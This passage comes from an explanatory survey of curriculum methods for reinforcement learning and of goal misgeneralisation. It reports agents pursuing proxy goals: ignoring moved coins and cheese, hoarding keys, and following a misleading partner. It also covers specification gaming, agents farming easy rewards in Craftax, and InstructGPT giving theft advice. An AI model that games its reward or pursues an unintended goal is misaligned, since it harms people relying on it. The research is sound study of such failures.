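| Full-range randomisation | 34.9% | 3.9% | 30.2% | 0 |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6% | 13.2% | 38.6% | 4 |
| Mixed randomisation | 61.2% | 15.8% | 42.5% | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 19.1% | 45.8% | 13 |
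| Robust level replay | 45.9% | 8.3% | 38.3% | 0 |
| Level replay scored by learnability | 45.1% | 10.3% | 40.5% | 5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 16.0% | 45.1% | 11 |
| ACCEL with edits that enlarge obstacles | 49.4% | 10.7% | 42.2% | 5 |
| The same, scored by learnability | 57.0% | 15.4% | 41.4% | 4 |
| ACCEL scored by recent improvement | 64.0% | 17.5% | 40.4% | 7 |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 4.1% | 37.3% | 1 |
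| PAIRED, protagonist imitates antagonist | 29.5% | 4.1% | 37.2% | 0 |
| PAIRED, students imitate each other | 24.6% | 4.4% | 21.1% | 7 |
| PAIRED's score with ACCEL's buffer and edits | 33.3% | 5.7% | 40.7% | 5 |

Full-range randomisation reached no top group on any robot. The terrain curriculum reached the most, although it has no regret estimate and no buffer.

Counting how often a method makes the top group is only a rough measure, because a method with erratic results can get in easily. On the W01-TEK's mild levels, the PAIRED version in which the students imitate each other averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points over five runs. It counts as part of the top group because so much variation makes it hard to establish a difference from the best method. Easy randomisation averaged 90.2% but missed the group, because its results were consistent enough to show that it was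 slightly worse than the best method.

The imitation steps come from *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), which used them to bring PAIRED close to the replay methods in simpler environments. Here, however, one-way imitation changed PAIRED's success on mild levels by at most 1.3 points on any robot. Two-way imitation gave the best results on Spot, but on the Go2, agents trained with it succeeded in only 0.2% of mild levels.

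### How much the easy start explains

Restricting randomisation to easy levels raised the Go1's success on mild levels from 34.9% to 61.6%. The ceiling is about 70%, because even a robot that followed every command perfectly would not cover the required distance in the remaining episodes. ACCEL starts from the same easy levels and also scores, stores and edits levels, but it reached only 53.7%. On mild levels, training on easy levels was enough to explain the gains over full-range randomisation.

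Full-range randomisation includes mild levels but almost never draws them. Five of the eight numbers set the size of the obstacles. The chance that a uniform draw leaves all five at no more than a quarter of their maximum is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

Lack of practice on mild levels can't be the whole explanation, though, because full-range randomisation also did badly at full difficulty. It succeeded in 3.9% of those levels despite having trained on that kind of level, while easy randomisation succeeded in 13.2% without any training on obstacles that large. A robot that falls over in nearly every episode probably has few successes to learn from, so it may learn more about hard ground by first learning to walk on easy ground.

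Results from the W01-TEK robot support this explanation. Gilewicz and colleagues had set the obstacle sizes to suit that robot, so that most full-range levels would be neither trivial nor impossible. Easy randomisation raised its success on mild levels by only 5.7 percentage points, from 84.5% to 90.2%.

Choosing levels by score did help in some comparisons. Robust level replay draws new levels from the same distribution as full-range randomisation, so any difference must come from how it chooses among them. It raised success on mild levels by 11 points on the Go1 and 12.6 points on Barkour, although it used about a fifth of its steps to test levels rather than to train. It made no significant difference on the other three robots. Even on the Go1 and Barkour, switching to easy levels helped far more, raising success by 26.7 and 38.6 points.

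Curricula helped more on held-out terrain. The next table compares full-range and mixed randomisation with the best of the fourteen methods on each robot.

| Robot | Full-range | Mixed | Best method | Share of the gap that mixed randomisation closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% (ACCEL with enlarging edits) | 92% |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 42.5% | 45.8% (terrain curriculum) | 79% |
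| Go2 | 20.4% | 27.4% | 33.4% (ACCEL) | 54% |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 34.2% | 45.2% (replay scored by learnability) | 52% |
| Spot | 9.9% | 11.8% | 23.2% (PAIRED with two-way imitation) | 14% |

On four of the five robots, a better fixed distribution therefore accounted for at least half of the improvement. The true share is probably a little higher, because the lead of the best of fourteen methods is usually partly luck. Still, the ACCEL curriculum beat mixed randomisation by 2.6 to 6 points on held-out terrain on every robot except the W01-TEK.

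The ranking also depends on the test. On the Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the best method on mild levels was not the best on held-out terrain. For example, easy randomisation and the terrain curriculum scored almost the same on the Go1's mild levels but were 7.2 points apart on its held-out terrain. A robot learns to walk on easy levels but gets little practice with tall stairs or wide trenches.

Longer training might change the results, since performance on the Go1 and Barkour was still improving when training ended. The learnability method also only approximates the one by Rutherford and colleagues. It uses their score with the buffer from level replay, but omits their regular search through a large new set of levels.

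### Better scores in recent work

Mead and colleagues propose a regret estimate that looks for missed opportunities. Suppose a student's expected return is 0.3 at the start of a maze, and rises to 0.8 once it has picked up a key. If the environment has no randomness, the best policy could repeat the same steps, so it must be able to get at least 0.8. The regret is therefore at least 0.5 (ignoring discounting). In general, if $V(s_t)$ is the student's true expected return from state $s_t$, then

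$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_t \left[\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right] - V(s_0).$$

Their score, maximised negative advantage, builds on this bound. It is high when the student reaches a promising position and then does worse than predicted. If the value network's predictions are too high, an impossible level may also score highly, so the method gives zero to any level the student has never solved. This has the same drawback as $p(1-p)$, because it also rejects levels that are solvable but still too hard.

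Mead and colleagues combine the score with a generator that builds each part of a level just before the student sees it. PAIRED's generator gets one reward for a whole maze, so it is hard to learn which wall was useful. Building the maze in stages allows a reward for each part. They report that the combination beats existing methods, especially in large mazes where random draws seldom require the student to find a key.

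*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps positive value loss but adds a second term, the error of a network that predicts what the environment will do next. It also favours levels that seem to help the student with other levels. On 12 unfamiliar mazes, its agents solved 22% more (in relative terms) than ACCEL's after the same number of updates.

Comparing methods by number of updates can be misleading, because updates take longer with some methods than with others. In their timings, 10,000 updates took 5.8 hours with domain randomisation, 12.9 with ACCEL and 13.8 with TRACED, so randomisation could make more than twice as many updates in the same time. TRACED still did better after 10,000 updates than randomisation did after 20,000, which took 12.4 hours.

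Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret altogether. They make a trial update to the policy using one level and measure how far its weights move. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that most improves the return in that level, the improvement is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ here stand for the weights before and after the update. On unfamiliar mazes, PACE scored 0.964 out of 1, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method they tested. These figures are averages that leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The formula is only a motivation for the score, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. It estimates improvement in the level itself, which need not help elsewhere, and a noisy update can also move the weights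 a long way.

Mitsides and colleagues use a language model to generate levels. Their method, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a survival game with a long sequence of skills to learn. It selects an earlier level by learnability and tells the language model how well the agent is doing. The language model then writes code for a new level, which can change the rules as well as the map. DiCode raised the average return by 17% over the strongest baseline, and its agents won some late-game fights that earlier methods never won.

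The project revealed a weakness in scores based on success rates. Craftax gives small rewards for easy things such as eating, and agents collected these instead of working towards a generated level's objective. Their low success rate made the level seem too hard, which gave the language model misleading information. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a large bonus for reaching the objective.

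### Choosing environments for agents that use images and text

The choice between a better training distribution and one that changes during training also arises for large models. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments for models that work with both images and text, each a type of task that can generate many levels. With computation fixed, adding environments did not reliably improve the models and sometimes made them worse.

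They therefore chose a smaller set before training. A language model first listed the abilities that each environment requires, such as identifying a target's position. The program then added environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and avoiding any that resembled one already in the set. It also avoided conflicts, where learning one task changes the network's weights in a direction that harms another. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 core abilities.

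Zhu and colleagues also designed a curriculum that starts with small puzzles and written help, such as a description of the image. The puzzles grow as the model improves. Once it can solve large ones, the curriculum removes some of the help and returns to small puzzles.

The table shows results in environments the models had not trained on. Single-turn figures are success rates, and multi-turn figures are normalised returns.

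| Training | 4 billion parameters, single-turn | 4 billion, multi-turn | 8 billion, single-turn | 8 billion, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random environments | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected environments | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 selected, with the curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

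Training on the selected set beat training on all 200 environments in every column, while training on a random set of the same size did not, so the benefit came from which environments were chosen, not from having fewer of them. When Zhu and colleagues left out the rule for avoiding conflicts, the smaller model's relative improvement in new environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%.

Selection produced a better fixed distribution, and the curriculum added a further gain. For the smaller model, that gain was only 1.1 points on single-turn tasks but 4.6 on multi-turn ones. Easier versions probably matter more in multi-turn tasks because a model that must make many correct moves in a row may almost never succeed at first.

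### When choosing levels pays

A curriculum is most useful when good training levels are rare and the designer cannot describe them in advance. Suppose one random maze in 10,000 requires a key. A student that trains on a million random mazes sees about 100 of them. A teacher that identifies these mazes can replay each one hundreds of times, and ACCEL can produce more by editing them. The designer could sample such mazes more often without a teacher, but only after working out that the student needs to practise using keys.

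A better fixed distribution can do as well as a curriculum when the designer already knows what makes levels hard and can adjust it directly, as with the size of obstacles on the ground. Mixed randomisation needed no score or buffer, used no more resources than full-range randomisation, and reached all four top groups on the W01-TEK. Where the training range contains many levels that are too hard, shrinking the obstacles is an obvious first step.

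Whether a curriculum is worth using depends on what the agent will face. If it will meet mostly mild versions of its training levels, a curriculum may work no better than a fixed distribution of easy levels. The evidence for curricula is stronger for unfamiliar terrain, the hardest levels and tasks that build up over many steps. Gilewicz and colleagues found no method that was best on every robot, so a designer with a new robot would have to test several. Those tests should include easy and mixed randomisation, because a curriculum that beats only full-range randomisation may do so because it trains on easier levels.

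## How can an agent trained on thousands of varied levels learn the wrong goal?

A success rate measures how often a policy fails in new levels, but not what it does when it fails. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, moves at random or dies, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

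### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires that the policy gets a low return in the new levels, and that a goal explains its behaviour there better than a set of reflexes does. To compare the two explanations, they calculate how probable the agent's path $\tau$ would be under each:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d).$$

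Each $R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward function. Each $d$ is a "device", a rule that turns observations into actions without reference to any goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each goal or device. The policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths.

For example, suppose a policy moves through an empty 20-by-20 grid in 20 moves, ten to the right and ten up. If the policy is a table with an arbitrary move for every square, the chance of this exact path is 1 in $4^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. If the policy is instead heading for one of the 400 squares by a random shortest path, the chance is 1 in 400 × 184,756, or about one in 74 million, because there are 184,756 shortest paths to the square where it stopped. The path is about 15,000 times more likely if the policy has a goal, so the goal is the better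 explanation. If the policy had wandered back and forth, its path would not have been a shortest path to any square.

Langosco and colleagues tried their definition on a grid of this size. They wrote rules by hand to imitate what a policy might do after training with the goal always in the same square. A lower number in the table means a better explanation.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
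|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual square, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the capability failure, but it does not distinguish a path to the old square from a path to the new one. Only the low return shows that the agent has misgeneralised its goal rather than succeeded.

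*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. A system is capable of a task if it needs only quick tuning to do it well, such as a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead.

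The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose the household robot from the first section heads for the sink when the cup is on the windowsill, and could not grip this cup even with some extra training. Langosco and colleagues' definition would still cover this case, because the robot acts as if it had a goal and gets little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

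Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that neither definition fixes what counts as a low reward. Langosco and colleagues do not formally define low reward, and Shah and colleagues set no reference value, although they show a random policy's score for comparison in two examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, which compares the policy with the best possible one, but a policy can fall short of the best and still be useful.

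Marklund and colleagues therefore propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this baseline is harmful. To measure the harm, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the baseline is worth 10 and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, an agent that produces an outcome worth 4 has lost 60% of the difference between the two.

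### A correct reward can leave the goal open

In goal misgeneralisation, the designer rewards the right thing, but the agent scores badly by that same reward once the situation changes. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect, because more than one goal fits it. Specification gaming, by contrast, comes from a faulty reward. If a designer wants an agent to collect a coin but rewards it for every metre it moves to the right, an agent that runs past the coin still earns the full reward.

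To tell a faulty reward from a wrongly learned goal, one can score the unwanted behaviour with the reward used in training. A high score points to a faulty reward. But it is not always possible to know what score the behaviour would have received. For example, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps training included so few harmful questions that a model that always answered informatively would have earned as much reward as one that did so only when it was harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

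### Three games in which training did not separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of modified Procgen games. In the original games, agents had needed fewer levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

In CoinRun, the terrain, obstacles and enemies changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

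An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and found that their agent missed it somewhat less often, which might mean that the coin attracted the agent a little. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar advantage of 3.63%. It suggests a simpler explanation, that the trained agent may just be better at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 100 million training levels, and their agent also ran past the coin. Making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score, which suggests that the agent collected coins only by accident.

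In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The mazes vary in layout, background texture and size, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze. When they then placed it at random, the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

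The third game, Keys and Chests, also takes place in random mazes. Each key opens one chest and is then used up, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Every training level had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that collected all the keys and opened chests along the way lost very little reward.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

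What counts as a low reward matters in this game. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 100-step detour reduces the value of a delayed chest by only about 10%, whereas an agent that never returns from the corner loses the whole reward for that chest.

### The wrong kind of variety

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralisation:

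- The training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels.
- Some proxy goal goes together with the intended goal in training, but comes apart from it in the new levels.

They stress that these conditions are not sufficient, because an agent might learn the intended goal anyway.

Domain randomisation helps to meet the first condition but can leave the proxy in place. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, however much the terrain varies, just as the lamp always marked the right door. An agent trained on a handful of levels might memorise its jumps and fall into the first unfamiliar pit, while one trained on 100,000 levels gets past the pit but then runs past the coin if it has been moved. More varied terrain can therefore replace a capability failure with goal misgeneralisation.

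A standard test would not reveal the problem, because its levels also have the coin at the right-hand end. The agent missed fewer coins when Langosco and colleagues also varied the coin's position, placing it at random in some training levels.

### A partner that was always right

The researchers designed these games so that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case that arose in an agent built for another purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) introduced MEDAL-ADR, an agent intended to learn by watching others. ADR stands for automatic domain randomisation.

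The agent moves around a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. It has to enter them in an order that changes from task to task and that it is not told. Each correct sphere earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. With five spheres, an order chosen at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. A partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, so the agent can follow it. Because the partner disappears for parts of the episode, the agent also has to remember the route.

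The positions and colours of the spheres were random, and so was their order. Automatic domain randomisation varied seven more things:

- the size of the world
- the density of obstacles that the agent has to walk around
- the density of obstacles that it has to jump over or crouch under
- the height of the bumps in the ground
- how closely spaced the bumps are
- the partner's speed
- how often the partner disappears or returns.

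In all these worlds, the simulator gave the partner the correct order every time, and Bhoopchand and colleagues confirm that the agent met only near-perfect experts in training. Following the partner, when it was present, therefore reliably earned reward.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to an incorrect sphere. The agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy. It could have noticed the mistake, because its inputs included the points it had just gained or lost. Bhoopchand and colleagues had seen a similar failure, in which the agent kept repeating a wrong route after the partner that demonstrated it had gone.

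The agent's skills transferred much better. It could still learn and remember the route when up to 30% of its partner's movement was noise, even though its training partners had never moved erratically. However, it had not learned to cope with a partner that took the wrong route.

The same agent also shows why the type of failure matters. When Shah and colleagues flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 points. When this agent followed the misleading partner, it got a large negative score, so by Marklund and colleagues' baseline it was worse than having no agent.

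Automatic domain randomisation may have strengthened the agent's dependence on its partner. OpenAI's original version widened a range when the agent performed well. Bhoopchand and colleagues instead widened it when the partner's presence improved the agent's score enough, including any improvement that lasted after the partner left. They chose this rule so that learning from the partner would stay worthwhile.

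In an earlier run with small, flat worlds and no automatic randomisation, the agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the partner's route, and finally to work out the correct order by trial and error. When automatic randomisation gradually enlarged the worlds, the agent never reached that last stage. An agent that could try different orders for itself might have been harder to mislead. As a more direct remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with partners that make mistakes or have different objectives.

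### Short episodes and arithmetic questions

A proxy can also persist because training episodes end too early. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for collecting an apple and loses a point for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

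Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes loses little by always preferring shields to apples. In the longer test, that agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields rather than apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

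More practice on short episodes would probably not have helped, since every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, until its performance stopped improving. The reward did distinguish apples from shields, because only apples earned points. The agent trained on short episodes had only partly adopted the proxy. Once the monsters were gone, it collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but it did not switch to apples as fully as the other agents did.

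The last example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind introduced in 2021, with ten worked examples. In each, a computer evaluates an expression such as $j + o - 6$ by asking for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. The letters and numbers varied, but every example had exactly two unknowns.

When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher correctly asked for the missing values and then answered. When there were no unknowns, it asked a needless question first. For example, it replied "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, although the prompt told it to give the answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Gopher also made some arithmetic errors, which are capability failures.

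Langosco and colleagues' first condition is harder to apply to Gopher, because ten examples with two unknowns each are not varied enough to teach a model arithmetic or how to hold a conversation. Gopher had learned those skills earlier, from a large body of text. The skills and the goal can therefore come from different stages of training, and a narrow final stage can leave the goal unclear even if the earlier training was very broad.

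### Is it right to speak of a goal?

One could object that describing these systems as having goals reads too much into their behaviour. The CoinRun agent is a neural network that turns an image into a button press, and "move right, and jump if something is in the way" might describe it just as well. Gopher may only have copied a pattern, since every example in its prompt had questions before the answer.

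The usual reply is that the definitions concern only behaviour. Shah and colleagues base theirs on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. They state that a system need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish their results from mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network searches for actions that serve an objective of its own, and they do not claim to have shown this in any of their agents.

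On this view, a goal is worth attributing to an agent if it predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations. The goal of reaching the top right corner predicts where the maze agent will end up in a maze it has never seen, which a memorised list of turns does not. There is similar evidence that MEDAL-ADR follows its partner. Each of its tasks can be done equally well in two orders, one the reverse of the other. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit that the agent completed went in the direction its partner had shown.

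The reply works less well where reflexes would produce the same behaviour, as they might in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues meant their formula to settle such cases, but they applied it only to the artificial paths on the grid. They acknowledge that prior weights for the goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on which devices the formula includes. In their grid, a device could detect only the kind of square in front of it, and a richer set of devices might explain more of the behaviour.

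Shah and colleagues' definition has a different weakness, because almost any behaviour does some task perfectly. The agent with the upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map, so one could say its goal was to stay there. To exclude such cases, Shah and colleagues require their examples to involve a non-trivial task, but deciding what is trivial takes judgement.

Skill and goal can also be hard to separate inside an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by proposing targets and then judging whether they can reach them. It accepts the distinction between skill and goal as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but in these agents a mistake about what is reachable can lead to a bad choice of target. Better judgement of their own abilities therefore reduces failures of both skill and goal.

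For many practical purposes, the behavioural description is enough. A designer who sees the household robot go to the sink instead of the cup knows that the cup's position needs to vary in training, whatever is happening inside the network. The objection matters more when we predict what an agent will do in very different situations. In ordinary levels, a CoinRun agent with a reflex to run right would behave the same as one that planned to reach the end of the level. But if a wall blocked the way to the right, the first would keep pushing against it, while the second might turn back and look for another route.

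## How often must training levels separate the intended goal from a proxy?

In the original CoinRun game, every coin is at the right-hand end, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs right loses no reward. If the designer moved the coin in a few levels, that agent would lose reward in them. Training might still not correct it, because rare levels have little influence on the average return. The number of levels needed depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in them, and on how close training gets to the highest possible average return.

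### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the intended goal with one particular proxy goal. Let $\tilde{V}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return under the proxy, and keep $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the intended goal. The policy can observe the whole level, for example as a complete map of a maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

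$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde{V}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\theta).$$

In such a level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses any reward. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

$$V(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

Suppose a mouse is meant to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach, the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. This would be perfect under the proxy but earn nothing under the intended goal, so the level is distinguishing. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse,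 every policy earns zero under the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing even when the cheese is outside the corner.

A level counts as distinguishing if some way of pursuing the proxy loses substantial reward, even if other ways lose little. For example, the mouse could visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese, which is also optimal for the proxy and loses only a little reward through the delay.

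Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a shift in which a share $\alpha$ of the levels is $C$-distinguishing in training, and the share rises to $\beta$ in deployment. The most worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one, because the agent then rarely meets a distinguishing level until people are relying on it.

### How a policy can pursue the proxy and still score well

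Training rarely finds the policy with the highest average return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that return as a possible result of training. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return there.

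The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In every $C$-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than $C$. The definition guarantees that such a way exists.
2. In every other level, it pursues the proxy in any optimal way. If the level is non-distinguishing, this is also optimal for the intended goal and loses nothing.
3. In training, it therefore loses at most 1 in a share $\alpha$ of the levels and nothing in the rest. Its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$, so it counts as near-optimal.
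4. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

Suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy earns a reward of 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones, while the best policy earns 1 in both. The proxy policy averages 0.99 in training, but it averages 0 if deployment consists only of distinguishing levels. A designer who stopped training at an average of 0.99 could not tell from that number whether the agent had learned the intended goal.

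The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely. Some policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best do look for the cheese in every level, and the theorem does not predict which policy training will find.

### When the share is large enough

The same arithmetic also shows when training rules out a policy. If a policy loses at least $C$ in every distinguishing level, its average loss in training is at least $\alpha C$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha C$, training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average cannot produce that policy.

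With a slack of 0.02, distinguishing levels must make up more than 2% of training if the proxy loses all the reward in each of them, more than 4% if it loses half, and more than 40% if it loses a twentieth. A proxy that loses little reward is therefore much harder to rule out, although it also does less harm in deployment.

This limit excludes only policies that pursue the proxy in every distinguishing level. An agent might learn to find the cheese in most places but still head for the corner when the cheese is far away. If pursuing the proxy loses half the reward, but the agent does so in only a quarter of the distinguishing levels, the share of such levels needed in training rises from 4% to 16%. This agent could still fail completely if the cheese were far away in every deployment level.

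The limit also assumes that the agent can see everything that matters. The robot choosing between two doors could see the parcel only by spending time at the windows. If the lamp was rarely wrong, even perfect training, with no slack, would teach the robot to follow the lamp.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents in CoinRun, varying the percentage of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Higher percentages reduced this further. They did not test any percentage between zero and 2%, so an even smaller one might have helped.

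In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained on levels whose coins were spread evenly over the last fifth also collected coins placed earlier, where none had appeared in training. Nearly all of its training levels had the coin before the very end, so running straight to the end was no longer a reliable way to earn the reward.

A similar change worked less well in the maze game. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer always in the corner itself.

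One possible explanation is that the larger region ruled out one proxy but left a similar one. A mouse that heads for the top right and then looks for the cheese there earns almost the full reward in all these training mazes. The share of distinguishing levels depends on which two goals are being compared. In the same training set, it can be close to 100% when the proxy is "go to the exact corner" and zero when the proxy is "go to the top right, then look around".

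This may matter less in CoinRun because the character has to cross the first four fifths of a level to reach the last fifth, so it passes near any coin placed earlier in the level. By contrast, a mouse heading for the top right may never go near cheese in the bottom left.

### Three mazes with a controlled share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple maze environments in which they could set the exact share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which every free square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. The agent sees the whole grid, moves one square at a time, and has at most 128 steps per episode. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in the first two environments, and 1 for each chest it opens in the third.

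| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together, anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

In the second environment, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot get the cheese. The third environment is modelled on the Keys and Chests game of Langosco and colleagues.

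These labels are approximate. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing, so a nominal share of 10% is closer to 9%.

The researchers used domain randomisation to train agents with different shares of distinguishing levels, which separate the intended goal from the proxy. The shares ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and they also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels. Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

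Randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels in training reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner, about 1% in Cheese on a Dish and about 10% in Keys and Chests. The agents that did badly in the distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary levels, so they had not simply lost their skills. In the distinguishing levels of the two cheese environments, they often reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted how many keys the agents carried, and the counts also suggested that the agents were pursuing the proxy.

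The change was also gradual within a maze. For Cheese in the Corner, the tests used 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with a higher share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy generally found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in others.

Training only on levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy can make agents worse at ordinary levels. This happened in Keys and Chests to agents trained only with plenty of keys, which had never had to manage with the few keys that ordinary levels provide.

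### More levels or a larger share?

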